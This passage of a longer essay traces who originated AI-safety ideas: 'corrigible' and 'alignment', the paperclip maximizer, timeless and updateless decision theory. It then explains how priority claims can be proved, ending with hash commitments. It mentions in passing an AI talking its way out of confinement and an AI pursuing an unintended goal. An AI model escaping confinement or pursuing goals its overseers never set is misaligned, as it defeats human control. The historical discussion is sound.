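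If Bensinger read MIRI's drafts correctly, they date the switch to within four weeks, but they don't show who proposed it. Russell plausibly suggested "alignment" to MIRI, but it would be wrong to say on this evidence that he coined the term, because he reportedly denies it.

"Alignment" is also harder to trace than "corrigible" because it is an ordinary word. MIRI's earlier papers had occasionally described an AI as aligned with human values, as one phrase among many. Russell was also talking about alignment in 2014, according to the earliest citation anyone in the discussion found. The phrase may have gradually become the name of a field as several people heard it and repeated it, which is unlikely to happen with a word as unusual as "corrigible".

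### Paperclips in 2003

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI that cares only about how many paperclips there are. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry last updated in October 2025, defines it as an AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and that values an outcome by adding up how many seconds each paperclip lasts. Two paperclips that last an hour are worth as much to it as one that lasts two hours, and people matter only as a means to making paperclips. A powerful enough paperclip maximizer could destroy humanity without malice, by using the resources we need to survive.

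On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list about the kind of hostile AI that worried him. He expected it to have only one of the qualities under discussion, "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips without explaining them or presenting them as a new idea.

That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, presented a paper at a conference held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips as an example twice. Bostrom first argued that an AI need not have humanlike motives, and that its sole goal could be "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". He added that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He returned to the example when discussing how well-meaning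 programmers might make a big mistake in designing an AI's goals. The AI might then transform the earth, and later parts of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public mention, about four and a half months before the conference. This doesn't show that he thought of the idea first, because conferences usually collect papers months in advance and Bostrom could have written the passages before March. The reference list is weak evidence of when he wrote them. Bostrom dated one of the works he cited 2003, so he was probably still working on the references that year, but he could have drafted the rest earlier.

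Bostrom and Yudkowsky had many chances to hear the example from each other. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, both were notable members of the list. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and for the idea that an AI's top goal should be friendliness, but he gave no source for the paperclips. He may have invented the example, heard it in conversation and forgotten, or thought that such a small illustration needed no citation. The LessWrong users who later debated the question didn't accuse either man of taking it from the other.

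The two people probably had a shared source, since they were on the same mailing list and chose the paperclip within a few months of each other. One may have got it from the other, or both from a conversation that nobody recorded. Independent invention is also possible, because a paperclip is a natural choice for something cheap and pointless, but it would be quite a coincidence.

### Checking Claude's search

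The debate on LessWrong began when a user compared the two texts and concluded that Bostrom looked like the original source. Yudkowsky had given no context for his remark, so the user thought Yudkowsky might have meant Bostrom's paper. The user also thought Bostrom might have misunderstood something Yudkowsky had said earlier in private. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then researched the dates, and its report appeared in the discussion.

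Claude found the conference dates and, from archived copies of Bostrom's homepage, worked out that the paper went online between 29 July and 5 August 2003. It also searched the archives of Extropians (about 130,000 messages) and SL4 (21,302 messages) and reported finding no mention of paperclips before March 2003. This is useful work that few people would do by hand, and Claude was properly cautious about the unknown date of writing.

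Bostrom's text matches what Claude reported, including the two citations of Yudkowsky and the lack of any credit for the paperclips. But the SL4 archive casts doubt on Claude's claim that the earliest discussion of paperclips there was in June 2004. In February 2004, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* about "making lots of paperclips, or creating a stable FAI" (a Friendly AI), evidently expecting readers to understand the reference.

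Perhaps Claude reasonably didn't count a passing remark as a discussion, but Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 is also just a passing remark. If the search missed a remark from 2004, it could have missed one from 2002. A search for "paperclip" could also miss "paper clip", and no search of these two archives would find a private email. Claude's failure to find anything earlier is therefore only moderate evidence that nothing earlier exists.

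The archived copies of the paper may also differ from what Bostrom submitted or presented. Claude reported that three captures, from August 2003 to April 2004, were identical, but a note on Bostrom's page describes the online text as a slightly revised version of the one in the conference volume. Bostrom's PDF copy on PhilPapers, a philosophy database, has the same paperclip passages and an older set of links for Yudkowsky's works. The printed volume would show whether the paperclips were in the original, but not when he wrote it.

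Yudkowsky himself thinks an earlier source remains to be found. On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, he said that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. He was more careful about claiming to have said "paperclips" first. He said people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly originated, and that if it did originate there, he was the first to use the word. In February 2023 he offered $200 for his original message about losing control of what an AI values and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Claude found no sign that anyone had claimed the money.

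The message he described is much more specific than the one from March 2003. He may be remembering a real message that nobody has found, or combining a short remark with things he said later. His mistaken memory about "corrigible" is a reason not to rely on his recollection alone, but he could still be right this time.

### The disputed lesson

Yudkowsky mainly objects to how the meaning of the paperclips changed as people retold the story. In MIRI's transcript of the podcast, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he says the original scenario involved a "tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip". In later versions, the story became one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He argues that nobody at a leading laboratory would be foolish enough to tell a powerful AI to make paperclips. He worries that it's technically difficult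 to give an AI *any* particular goal and have it keep that goal, so it might pursue something random and as worthless to us as paperclips.

Researchers now call these outer and inner alignment failures. An outer failure occurs when people specify the wrong goal, and an inner failure occurs when training produces an AI with a different goal from the one they specified, like the maze agent that learned to look for red objects. Claude classified the problem in Bostrom's paper as an outer failure and Yudkowsky's intended lesson as an inner one. It considered this difference consistent with independent invention.

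This division doesn't fit the 2003 texts neatly. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" only in 2019. In the first passage, Bostrom argues that an AI's goal can be completely arbitrary, which is close to what Yudkowsky later said he had meant. In the second, the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, but neither they nor any factory owner asks for paperclips. Bostrom does give the outer reading some support when he ends the paragraph by warning that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence. But a "big mistake in designing its goal system" could cover both kinds of failure.

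Yudkowsky's March 2003 message doesn't settle what he meant. It describes an AI devoted to paperclips but doesn't explain how it acquired that goal or mention molecules. In the same thread, he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose AI, as an example of a system that would be extremely effective, permanently hostile and not conscious. He gave a fuller explanation in the podcast and in a December 2018 tweet, in which he described an AI whose values seem "randomly-rolled" from our perspective. He may well have had this in mind in 2003, but the evidence is his own account fifteen years later.

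A difference in lessons would also be weak evidence that the example was invented twice. People often borrow an illustration to make their own point, and someone who had heard about the paperclips in conversation might easily have remembered the example but not the argument.

### Successive credits on LessWrong's wiki

LessWrong's wiki keeps its old revisions, so readers can see how the official attribution changed. The old wiki's entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credited Bostrom. Editors later renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer", after the paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in Yudkowsky's account. The Alignment Forum's copy of the revision history lists the newest changes first, which helps establish the order.

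| Stage | Who gets credit | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Original entry | "First described by Bostrom (2003)" | AIs with apparently harmless goals could be dangerous |
| Renamed entry | First discussed in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, around 2003 | Inner alignment failure, stated as a fact |
| Later revision | First mentioned by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list | Inner alignment failure, according to Yudkowsky |

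The first and last attributions could both be true. Bostrom's paper is the earliest known text to describe the scenario, in which an AI gets the wrong goal and converts the planet, while Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known mention of it. The editors changed "described" to "discussed" when they renamed the entry, and to "mentioned" in the later revision. A reader who saw only the latest attribution wouldn't learn that Bostrom wrote about paperclips in 2003.

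The middle version is the most relevant to private circulation because it credits a conversation. It could well be right, and it would explain why both men were using the example within months of each other. But LessWrong's entry gave only a rough date for these conversations, with no witness or quotation, so readers couldn't check the claim. Replacing it with a message that anyone can look up was an improvement, even if the conversations did happen.

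The later revision also improved the historical note by attributing the "originally intended lesson" to Yudkowsky, which is all the evidence supports. The editors had previously stated it as a fact. However, LessWrong's revised text says that he first mentioned a "squiggle maximizer" on the mailing list. He actually wrote "paperclips" in that message, and the squiggles came much later. A reader who searched the 2003 archive for "squiggle maximizer" would be unlikely to find the message.

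A revision history like this shows what the editors believed and when they changed their minds. It adds no evidence about 2003 unless an editor cites some. Readers can also easily mistake several pages that repeat the wiki for independent sources.

One LessWrong user called the framing of the edits "terrible". The user argued that the paperclip maximizer had become a concept with its own meaning and lessons, whatever its origin, and that the editors were removing it from the record by renaming the entry and retagging old posts. LessWrong now has separate entries for the two ideas, and the paperclip entry refers readers to the squiggle one.

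### Four objects of credit

Asking who invented the paperclip maximizer raises at least four questions: who came up with the concept of a very capable AI with a worthless goal, who named it, who chose paperclips as the example, and who came up with the lesson the example is supposed to teach. The answer to each may be a different person, and the evidence for one may not help with the others.

An unusual name is the easiest to trace. Miles deserves credit for "corrigible" even though he was naming somebody else's idea, much like C, who suggested a name for the problem in A's draft. A distinctive example is nearly as easy to search for, but people can adopt it without the argument it came with. A concept is harder to trace, because people can discuss it for years in words that nobody would think to search for. An interpretation is hardest when the original text is only a sentence long. What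 the author meant may have been clear to everyone on the list that week, but later readers have to rely on the author's memory.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also share the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal, including making paperclips. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky defends the thesis in his own words and says that somebody, he thinks Bostrom, named it. He objects slightly to the name because "orthogonal" suggests that intelligence and goals vary freely, whereas making a human smarter might change what that human values. His remark about who named the thesis is only about a dozen words long, and it leaves open who came up with the concept.

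Authors could do the same for the other terms. "A concept discussed at MIRI, which Robert Miles named in 2014" is accurate and barely longer than "coined by Robert Miles". For the paperclips, "first *known* mention" would be better than "first mentioned", because it allows for the message that Yudkowsky hopes someone will find.

When Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, one reader told him that scholarship about who came up with what doesn't help much in deciding what to do now. That's a fair objection to arguing about who was first for its own sake. The paperclip debate had a more practical side, because people were using the example's origin to argue about its correct meaning. But an accurate history doesn't settle how the example should be used. Even if Yudkowsky did mean inner alignment failure in 2003, researchers can still use paperclips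 to illustrate a badly chosen goal, as long as they don't claim that this was his point.

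## Ideas known to a small circle before anyone wrote them up

People could read the early texts on corrigibility and paperclips, and argued about who was behind them. By contrast, regular LessWrong readers knew by the summer of 2009 that Yudkowsky had a theory called timeless decision theory, and roughly what it was supposed to achieve. But he hadn't written it up, so they had to guess how it worked.

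### A theory with a name but no text

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. One of their standard puzzles is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor filled the boxes before you arrived. (The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969, so its name credits the person who thought of it rather than the person who published it.)

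According to causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because nothing you do now can change what is in them. People who follow this advice usually leave with $1,000. According to evidential decision theory, you should do whatever you would be gladdest to learn you had done, which means taking one box and leaving with a million. But that rule gives bad advice in other cases. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that causes throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum-chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't chew. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but a follower of evidential decision theory avoids it, because chewing it would be bad news about their genes.

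Yudkowsky had a decision rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and chews the gum in the chewing-gum problem. By his own account, it was "hidden background" in several of his posts about free will. On 13 August 2009, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He wrote that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had tried to combine some of the ideas from the forum's discussions with a few of his own.

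In Dai's theory, an agent treats the world as a program that runs the agent's code. It works out how the program would run for each answer its code could give, then gives the answer with the best expected result. Dai's first example was a case Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong that March. A reliable predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss. Dai's agent pays anyway, because it still gives heads and tails equal weight, and agreeing to pay gains $4,950 on average. People came to call this updateless decision theory, or UDT, because the agent doesn't discard the possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

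Dai explains where the ideas came from in a single sentence. He names Yudkowsky's theory, although readers had no text to look up, credits the forum as a group, and claims some ideas for himself without saying which. His account was honest but not detailed enough for anyone to divide up the credit later. One commenter objected that people in the thread kept mentioning timeless decision theory "as though it refers to something real", and asked everyone using the name, apart from Yudkowsky, what they thought they were talking about.

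Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He opened it by quoting Dai's complaint that an earlier mention of the theory's main idea would have saved people a lot of time guessing. He summarized the theory as choosing as though you controlled the output of the calculation you are carrying out, including every other instance of it. Suppose calculators on Mars and Venus are both working out 123 × 456. If you see 56,088 on one, you know what the other will show before any signal could pass between them. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same arithmetic. Similarly, if a predictor works out what you will do, its prediction depends on the same reasoning as your choice, so when you settle on one box you also settle the prediction.

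Yudkowsky called the post a list of starting ideas from which someone with enough background could recreate the theory. He said a proper explanation would take a small book, and he wasn't sure writing one was the best use of his time. He also said that anyone who had read his earlier series on quantum mechanics could infer that he wasn't bluffing. He was asking for credit based on his reputation, which may well have satisfied people who had followed him for years but gave strangers nothing to check.

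Readers soon tested the outline. One proposed a game in which a player submits an AI to compete against others that use timeless decision theory, and calculated that an AI using causal decision theory would score 6 points and a timeless one only 5. Yudkowsky found the case interesting but replied that, if he wanted to defend his original claim, he would say the game fell outside the class of problems the claim covered. He had listed a related difficulty as unsolved, but the reader had only an outline and had to ask him whether the example counted against the theory.

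The full paper, more than a hundred pages long, followed in 2010. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) published it itself rather than through a journal. From then on, people could cite a particular argument instead of a name.

### Who had what in 2009

Dai was the first to publish a worked-out proposal, but Yudkowsky's theory was older than Dai's post. The best evidence for this comes from Dai, who acknowledged the theory while proposing an alternative. But Dai could only vouch for the theory's existence and what he had heard about it, and we can't tell from its name which parts Yudkowsky had worked out by then.

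The credit for UDT also became simpler over time. In his August post, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems with "their" updateless decision theory. Two years later, McAllister (2011) published a short formal account called *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Naming only Dai is defensible, because he had written the posts that McAllister was formalising, and the reference list gives both. But a reader who starts from McAllister's title wouldn't suspect that Yudkowsky had credited two people. Naming a family of ideas after one person can also cause trouble for that person. Dai once had to explain that a proposal somebody was discussing as UDT matched none of the versions he had put forward.

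In 2002, Hal Finney raised ideas on a mailing list that Wei Dai thought were close to some of those behind timeless decision theory, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started. Dai sent what he later called a "proto-UDT" to a public list in March 2006.

We know about Joshua Von Korff because the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about their discussions in May 2007 and named him. Von Korff had apparently devised a procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also gives the right answer in a close variant of the chewing-gum case. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that did both. The post doesn't make clear when Von Korff came up with the procedure, or whether he ever wrote it down. Two theories can agree on both puzzles and have little else in common, so this isn't enough to call Von Korff an earlier inventor of timeless decision theory.

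### The argument over what counts

The complaints continued after the 2009 outline. In a later LessWrong thread, one participant said the rule for academic research was "if it's not published, it doesn't count." Another quoted the saying that real artists ship, called the theory vaporware, and asked what Yudkowsky would leave behind if he were hit by a bus. An advance that nobody had written down, this person argued, might as well not exist. A third argued that decision theory is mathematics, so nobody has invented a decision theory until they have the mathematics to back it up.

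Yudkowsky replied that he had explained enough for Dai and some others to understand the theory, and that any philosophically competent person who had read the books he referred to could rebuild it from the "Ingredients" post. He thought that when he invented something, his critics wanted a journal article, and that once he had the article they would want prominent supporters. He said he could easily have attached Greek letters to his main concepts, but he thought causal decision theorists had done this and then failed to notice how much work remained. He admitted that he hadn't managed to formalise part of his own central equation.

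Nesov took a position between the two. He did not think a result always has to appear in "a special ritual form" to have an impact, but he thought other people needed a clear, self-contained explanation that they could follow without turning it into a research project. Another participant had posted a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and a personal homepage, and it still received about eighty citations.

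The best argument in the thread is in a reply that appears to be Dai's. The outline had given the writer an intuitive understanding and some research ideas, but not enough to look for flaws. The writer proposed, as a standard for publication, that a reader should be able to find any flaw in an idea from its description. If timeless decision theory were flawed, someone trying to rebuild it would get stuck, with no way of knowing whether the mistake was Yudkowsky's or their own. Most people would give up or never start. Yudkowsky answered that he already knew of a couple of flaws, and that the outline should let a reader get as far as he had.

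Both sides had a point, because they meant different kinds of credit. Dai and others had understood Yudkowsky's idea and were building on it, so it would have been wrong to deny that he had one. But nobody could yet credit him with a theory that works, since outsiders couldn't test it thoroughly. The cryptographic design does little to support his case, because people could at least read it.

A strict version of the academic rule can also leave an idea with no credit. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, collected reviews of MIRI's papers. One reviewer read a paper on computer-checked proofs that included an idea Benya Fallenstein had proposed some time earlier. The reviewer believed the idea hadn't appeared in peer-reviewed work, so wasn't sure whether to count it as a contribution of the new paper, and decided not to. A reply points out that the idea had been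 through peer review for a 2014 conference. Otherwise, it would have received no credit as a new contribution because it was already known, or as earlier work because it hadn't been formally published.

Yudkowsky and Soares posted a paper on a successor, functional decision theory, in 2017. A philosophy journal rejected it, and one of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz identified the intuition behind the paper, that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The paper gave him a definite text to disagree with, which the critics in the earlier thread had wanted.

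### A problem from a private mailing list

Some of the people working on these theories had a private mailing list called "decision theory workshop". One of them was Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* is among the decision theories Yudkowsky cites. In April 2010 Drescher sent the list a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor".

In Drescher's version, the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent uses UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor completely. It does so, learns what is in the boxes, treats that as fixed, and takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the big box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and would have done better with a decision theory that the predictor could rely on to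 take one box.

Vladimir Slepnev, a member of the list, published the problem on LessWrong in May 2011 because people there had asked what the list was doing. He credited the problem to Drescher, gave the month, and reproduced Drescher's own description with his permission. He presented a formal version of the problem as his own work from about a month before. In this version, the agent searches all proofs up to some great length and the predictor searches only much shorter ones, but the predictor may assume that the agent's proofs never contradict each other. The agent will prove that taking one box is worth some amount X and taking both is worth X + $1,000. The predictor can work out that the agent will prove this, so it leaves the big box empty.

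Drescher then credited Dai and others, commenting that they had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with a similar difficulty, which he had distilled into the new problem. An email Dai sent to the list in January 2011 supports this. Dai wrote that he had first described the difficulty, without naming it, in a public comment under Yudkowsky's "Ingredients" post. In his example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, and one has vastly more time to think. That agent can calculate the other's choice like any other fact, and then betrays the other agent.

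This idea was first stated in public, then discussed on a private list, and made public again thirteen months later in a neater form. Dai deserves credit for an early statement of the difficulty, Drescher for turning it into a simple puzzle about one agent, and Slepnev for the formal version. We can say this with some confidence because Slepnev asked permission and named his source, which Tom failed to do for Nadia, and because Drescher corrected the record when he saw it.

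LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, which collects posts on the subject, is a stub without any history. It lists the 2011 post under Slepnev's username, cousin_it. Readers have to open the post to find Drescher's name and read the comments to find Dai's part.

### A solution that stayed private for longer

The January 2011 email also contained Dai's attempted solution, UDT2. An agent using UDT chooses an answer, while one using UDT2 chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the slower agent could turn itself into a program that cooperates only if the other agent turns into the same program within a time limit. The faster agent can still work out what its opponent will do, but no longer gains by betraying it.

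Outsiders learned about UDT2 in stages. When Slepnev published Drescher's problem, he mentioned that Dai had a tentative new decision theory that solved it, and joked that the margin and his own brain were too small to contain it. Readers therefore knew who had a solution but not what it was, as had once been the case with timeless decision theory.

In September 2013, Slepnev wrote at the top of *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* that most of the ideas were his and Paul Christiano's, "building on earlier ideas of Wei Dai". Further down, he credited Dai with the specific idea he was using, an approach that "optimizes over the next program to run, instead of the value to return". He called his own variant UDT1.5, partly to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong. This is about as good as credit for an unpublished idea gets, because readers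 can see both that Dai came first and which idea was his.

In January 2014 Dai described the idea in public himself. A LessWrong user had posted *Functional Side Effects*, which suggested that an agent should look for functions to run and take account of their side effects. Dai commented that this seemed very similar to what he had named UDT2 on the mailing list, and quoted a paragraph from his email. He said the user was probably going in the right direction, apart from the terminology, and didn't accuse them of anything. The user thanked him. The user seems to have come up with the idea independently, since they discussed Dai's published versions of UDT in detail and never mentioned this one. But Slepnev's one-sentence description had been public for four months, so we can't be certain.

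Another commenter said they had never understood why UDT2 wasn't just a special case of the original theory, and added that this had been Nesov's immediate response on the list. Nesov's criticism had been private for three years, and it became public under his name because the commenter remembered it. The commenter could have made the objection without mentioning Nesov, and nobody outside the list would have known that he had raised it.

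| | Agent simulates predictor | UDT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the private list | April 2010 | January 2011 |
| Outsiders could learn that it existed | May 2011 | May 2011 |
| Someone else described it in public | May 2011 (Slepnev) | September 2013 (Slepnev) |
| Outsiders could read the originator's words | May 2011 | January 2014 (one paragraph) |

Similar ideas kept appearing. In 2016 Dai made a modest claim to another proposal, commenting that it seemed the "obvious" next step, that he had suggested something like it on the list in 2011, and that others had made similar suggestions. Being first deserves less credit when several people reach the same idea independently, though it must be frustrating to keep citing an email that readers can't open.

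Dai eventually reposted the emails on LessWrong as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, explaining that he occasionally wanted to refer to them and the list was private. By then he was no longer very happy with UDT2. The same post includes two emails sent to a public list in 2007, because Dai couldn't find a way to link to them that worked for non-members. Other writers have linked to the reposted emails since at least June 2019, most recently in August 2026.

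An old email can still be hard for outsiders to understand after it is published. In the 2011 message, Dai calls Drescher's puzzle "Gary's Agent-Simulates-Predictor problem". Everyone on the list knew who Gary was, but when the email appeared on LessWrong, a reader had to ask, and someone gave his surname.

### Carl Shulman's conversations

Carl Shulman's influence seems to have spread largely through conversation, whereas Drescher and Dai at least put their ideas into emails. Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had given one podcast interview before *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In the introduction to that episode, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that many former guests had told him that "a lot of their biggest ideas have come directly from Carl". Patel added that this was especially true of ideas about an intelligence explosion,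 in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

Patel's account is second-hand, and it comes from an introduction, where a host has good reason to praise the guest. He didn't name the former guests or the ideas. But those guests were crediting someone else, which people don't often do for ideas they think are their own. The account is good evidence that Shulman has influenced many people's thinking on the subject, but it isn't enough to attribute a particular argument to him.

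The interview is more helpful. Shulman begins with an argument about computer chips. Over a long period, the computing power a dollar could buy grew about a millionfold, while the research effort needed to sustain this progress grew 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computing power per dollar and just over four doublings of effort, or nearly five for each doubling of effort. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power would also roughly double the number of researchers. That is far more than the next doubling requires, so each doubling could come sooner than the last, unless something else ran short.

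The figures come from the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which Shulman cited by name. He mentioned that he had done an early version of the analysis at MIRI ten years before, mainly with data from Intel and other large chip makers. A researcher tracing this idea would therefore have an organisation, an approximate date and a data source to start from, and a published paper to compare it with. Patel's listeners can also quote the argument from a transcript with Shulman's name and the time beside each remark.

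Some of Shulman's other conversations are on record too. He took part in the later discussions that MIRI published after Yudkowsky's exchange with Richard Ngo. MIRI's introduction, which *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* reproduces, lists him as a participant and describes the transcripts as a complete, lightly edited record of the channels. Rice's timeline also cites one of Shulman's LessWrong comments, alongside Easwaran's blog post, as a source for its decision theory entry on Von Korff.

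Written acknowledgements are less informative. One long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, about a theory of Dai's with little public writing behind it, thanks Shulman and ten other people "for discussion". If Patel's guests thanked him this way in their own work, a reader could not tell from the acknowledgements which ideas were his.

Shulman could also get too much credit. Patel called him "the source", but someone who talks to many researchers will pass on other people's ideas along with his own, and listeners who remember only the conversation may credit him with both. Shulman named his sources in the interview, including the chip paper and later work by Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI models are getting harder to improve. His friends may not have remembered those names as well as they remembered his. A guest who wrote "Shulman explained the chip figures to me" would give him credit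 that a reader could check, without claiming that he was the first to work them out.

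## How a claim to an earlier origin can be proved and judged

When Wei Dai reposted his emails from the private decision theory list, other members still had copies and could have objected if he had changed anything. Few people who claim an old idea have records that others can check this way. Suppose Nadia reads Omar's write-up of an experiment in which a tester gives an AI system every task twice, and complains that the idea was hers. She might mean that she had it before Omar did or that Omar got it from her, and each claim needs its own evidence.

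Nadia's claim raises three separate questions. Did she have the idea by a particular date? Did it reach Omar, directly or through other people, before he wrote it up? Do the two versions share details so specific that two people probably wouldn't have arrived at them separately? If she can prove only the date, Omar may well have come up with the idea independently.

### Version history and comments

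Many private drafts are Google Docs, which keep a version history. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* explains how to open earlier versions and see who changed what. This history can date a paragraph and tie it to an account, but it can't show who had the idea, because the person typing may have been writing down something a friend said.

Google warns that it may occasionally merge a document's revisions. If someone wrote a sentence on Monday and rewrote it on Thursday, the Monday wording might be lost. Naming a version prevents this, and a document can have up to 40 named versions. An author who names one "Sent to B, C and D, 3 March" can later show what those three people could read.

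People who can only comment on a document can't see its version history, so the author controls most of the evidence about what commenters contributed. The file's owner can also permanently delete every version that nobody has named, or only the versions before a chosen point. Deleted text can survive in the history, as Conjecture warned its staff, but only as long as the owner keeps it there. An owner may have cleared the history to protect a secret, so a missing history doesn't prove bad faith.

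Copying a file can also obscure who wrote what and when. Google (2017) added an option to carry comments and suggestions into a copy, each with a note that it came from the original document, but someone has to select that option. The copy starts its own version history, so a paragraph that four people wrote over a year may look as if one person pasted it in one afternoon. Anyone investigating a claim should therefore ask for the original file.

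Comments are often better evidence than the version history, because a comment names its writer and the author may have answered it. If B objects to a step in the argument and A replies "good point, I'll add this", the exchange shows both when B raised the objection and that A saw it. A commenter who thinks a remark might matter can save a copy of the page that day or send the same point by email.

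### Emails and witnesses

An email leaves one copy with the sender and another with the recipient, so if either person changes their copy, the other can reveal it. Many mail services also sign outgoing messages, and an expert can sometimes use the signature to check whether anyone has altered the text since, so Nadia should keep the original message. A screenshot is much weaker evidence because anyone can fake one in a few minutes. An email to Omar would also help prove that he had access to the idea, though only a reply from him would show that he had read it.

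If the idea travelled by conversation, witnesses may be all there is. Yudkowsky's mistaken memory of coining "corrigible" is a good warning about them.

An investigator can still make witnesses more useful by questioning Tom and Lena separately. Tom should describe the lunch before he reads Omar's write-up, or he may fill gaps in his memory with details from it. Incidental details also help, such as which example Nadia used or what objection Tom raised, because a witness who remembers only "something about tests" could be recalling a different conversation. Tom's account would be especially persuasive because he would be admitting that he passed on a friend's idea without naming her.

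### A hash commitment, step by step

Nadia could also have prepared evidence in advance, without telling anyone her idea. A hash function is a procedure that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. One of the most widely used, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). She would use it like this:

1. She writes down the idea: "Give the system each task twice, once disguised as a test, and compare."
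2. Her computer generates a random string, such as 9f2c61e07b4da835c1f06e92d7483ab5.
3. She joins the string and the sentence, with a colon between them, and runs SHA-256 on the result.
4. She posts the 64-character code somewhere public and keeps the sentence and the string to herself.
5. When she wants to claim the idea, she publishes both. Anyone can join them in the same way, run SHA-256 and check that the code matches.

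The code hides the sentence because nobody knows a practical way to run SHA-256 backwards, so a reader can only guess the input and test each guess. Without the random string, someone who knew what Nadia was working on might find her sentence this way, since a few million likely sentences can be tested in a moment. With the string, even someone who had guessed her sentence word for word would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings to try.

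The code also ties Nadia to her exact sentence, because even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. The SHA-256 code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end it begins ef537f25. No publicly known method can find a second text with the same code, so Nadia can't wait to see which idea succeeds and then write a sentence to match. She also needs the exact text to prove her claim, so she can easily ruin the commitment by accident if she loses the string, or corrects a comma in her notes and forgets the old version.

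Long before computers, scientists wanted to be able to prove that they had made a discovery first without revealing it. An answer to the LessWrong question *Is there a convenient way to make "sealed" predictions?* describes how Galileo circulated a jumble of letters and later unscrambled it into a Latin sentence about seeing the most distant planet in triple form. He had seen Saturn's rings without realising what they were. An anagram hides a sentence fairly well but doesn't prove which sentence was meant, because the same letters can make more than one. Kepler rearranged Galileo's into some bad Latin about two moons of Mars. A sealed note avoids this problem, but everyone has to trust whoever keeps it. Lavoisier left one with the French Academy of Sciences in 1772, recording that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn.

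A hash commitment doesn't prove authorship. Tom could have gone home after lunch, hashed Nadia's idea and posted the code that evening. If she had waited a week to post hers, his would be earlier. A commitment also doesn't prove that anyone else had access to the idea, because nobody can learn an idea from its code. If Nadia had committed to the idea and told no one, the commitment would help Omar, since he couldn't have taken the idea from her. The date is only as reliable as the place where she posted the code, so a comment on a site that other people run is much better than a page of her own, which she could backdate.

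### Twenty sealed ideas

Someone can also cheat by sealing many guesses and revealing only one that turns out to be right. If they seal twenty guesses about why a training method fails, each with an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 64%. They can leave the other nineteen as unexplained strings of characters or never mention them.

Someone who commits to twenty guesses and later reveals only the correct one did have that idea by the date claimed, so the commitment isn't false. But it makes them look far more perceptive than they were, and a reader might reasonably give them less credit than someone who believed in a single idea and developed it. If the twenty guesses covered every plausible answer, they deserve hardly any credit for including the right one.

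George, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who works in AI, tried to deal with this by building a free web app for sealed claims. It hashes each claim with a random string, much as Nadia did, and publishes the claim automatically on a date the user chooses. Users can't delete a sealed claim, because George wanted to stop people from making many similar claims and keeping only the accurate ones. Someone could presumably still spread their guesses over several accounts.

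The app is less suitable for dangerous ideas. Its server receives each claim unencrypted and sends it to an OpenAI moderation service, and George could decrypt a claim early. It is safer for someone with an infohazard to hash it on their own computer. They can get much of the benefit of George's rule by numbering their commitments publicly and promising to reveal all of them, or to explain any they withhold. George quotes a LessWrong prediction from 2011 that used an older hash function, SHA-1. Researchers have since made two different files with the same SHA-1 code, so SHA-256 or something at least as strong is a safer choice for new commitments.

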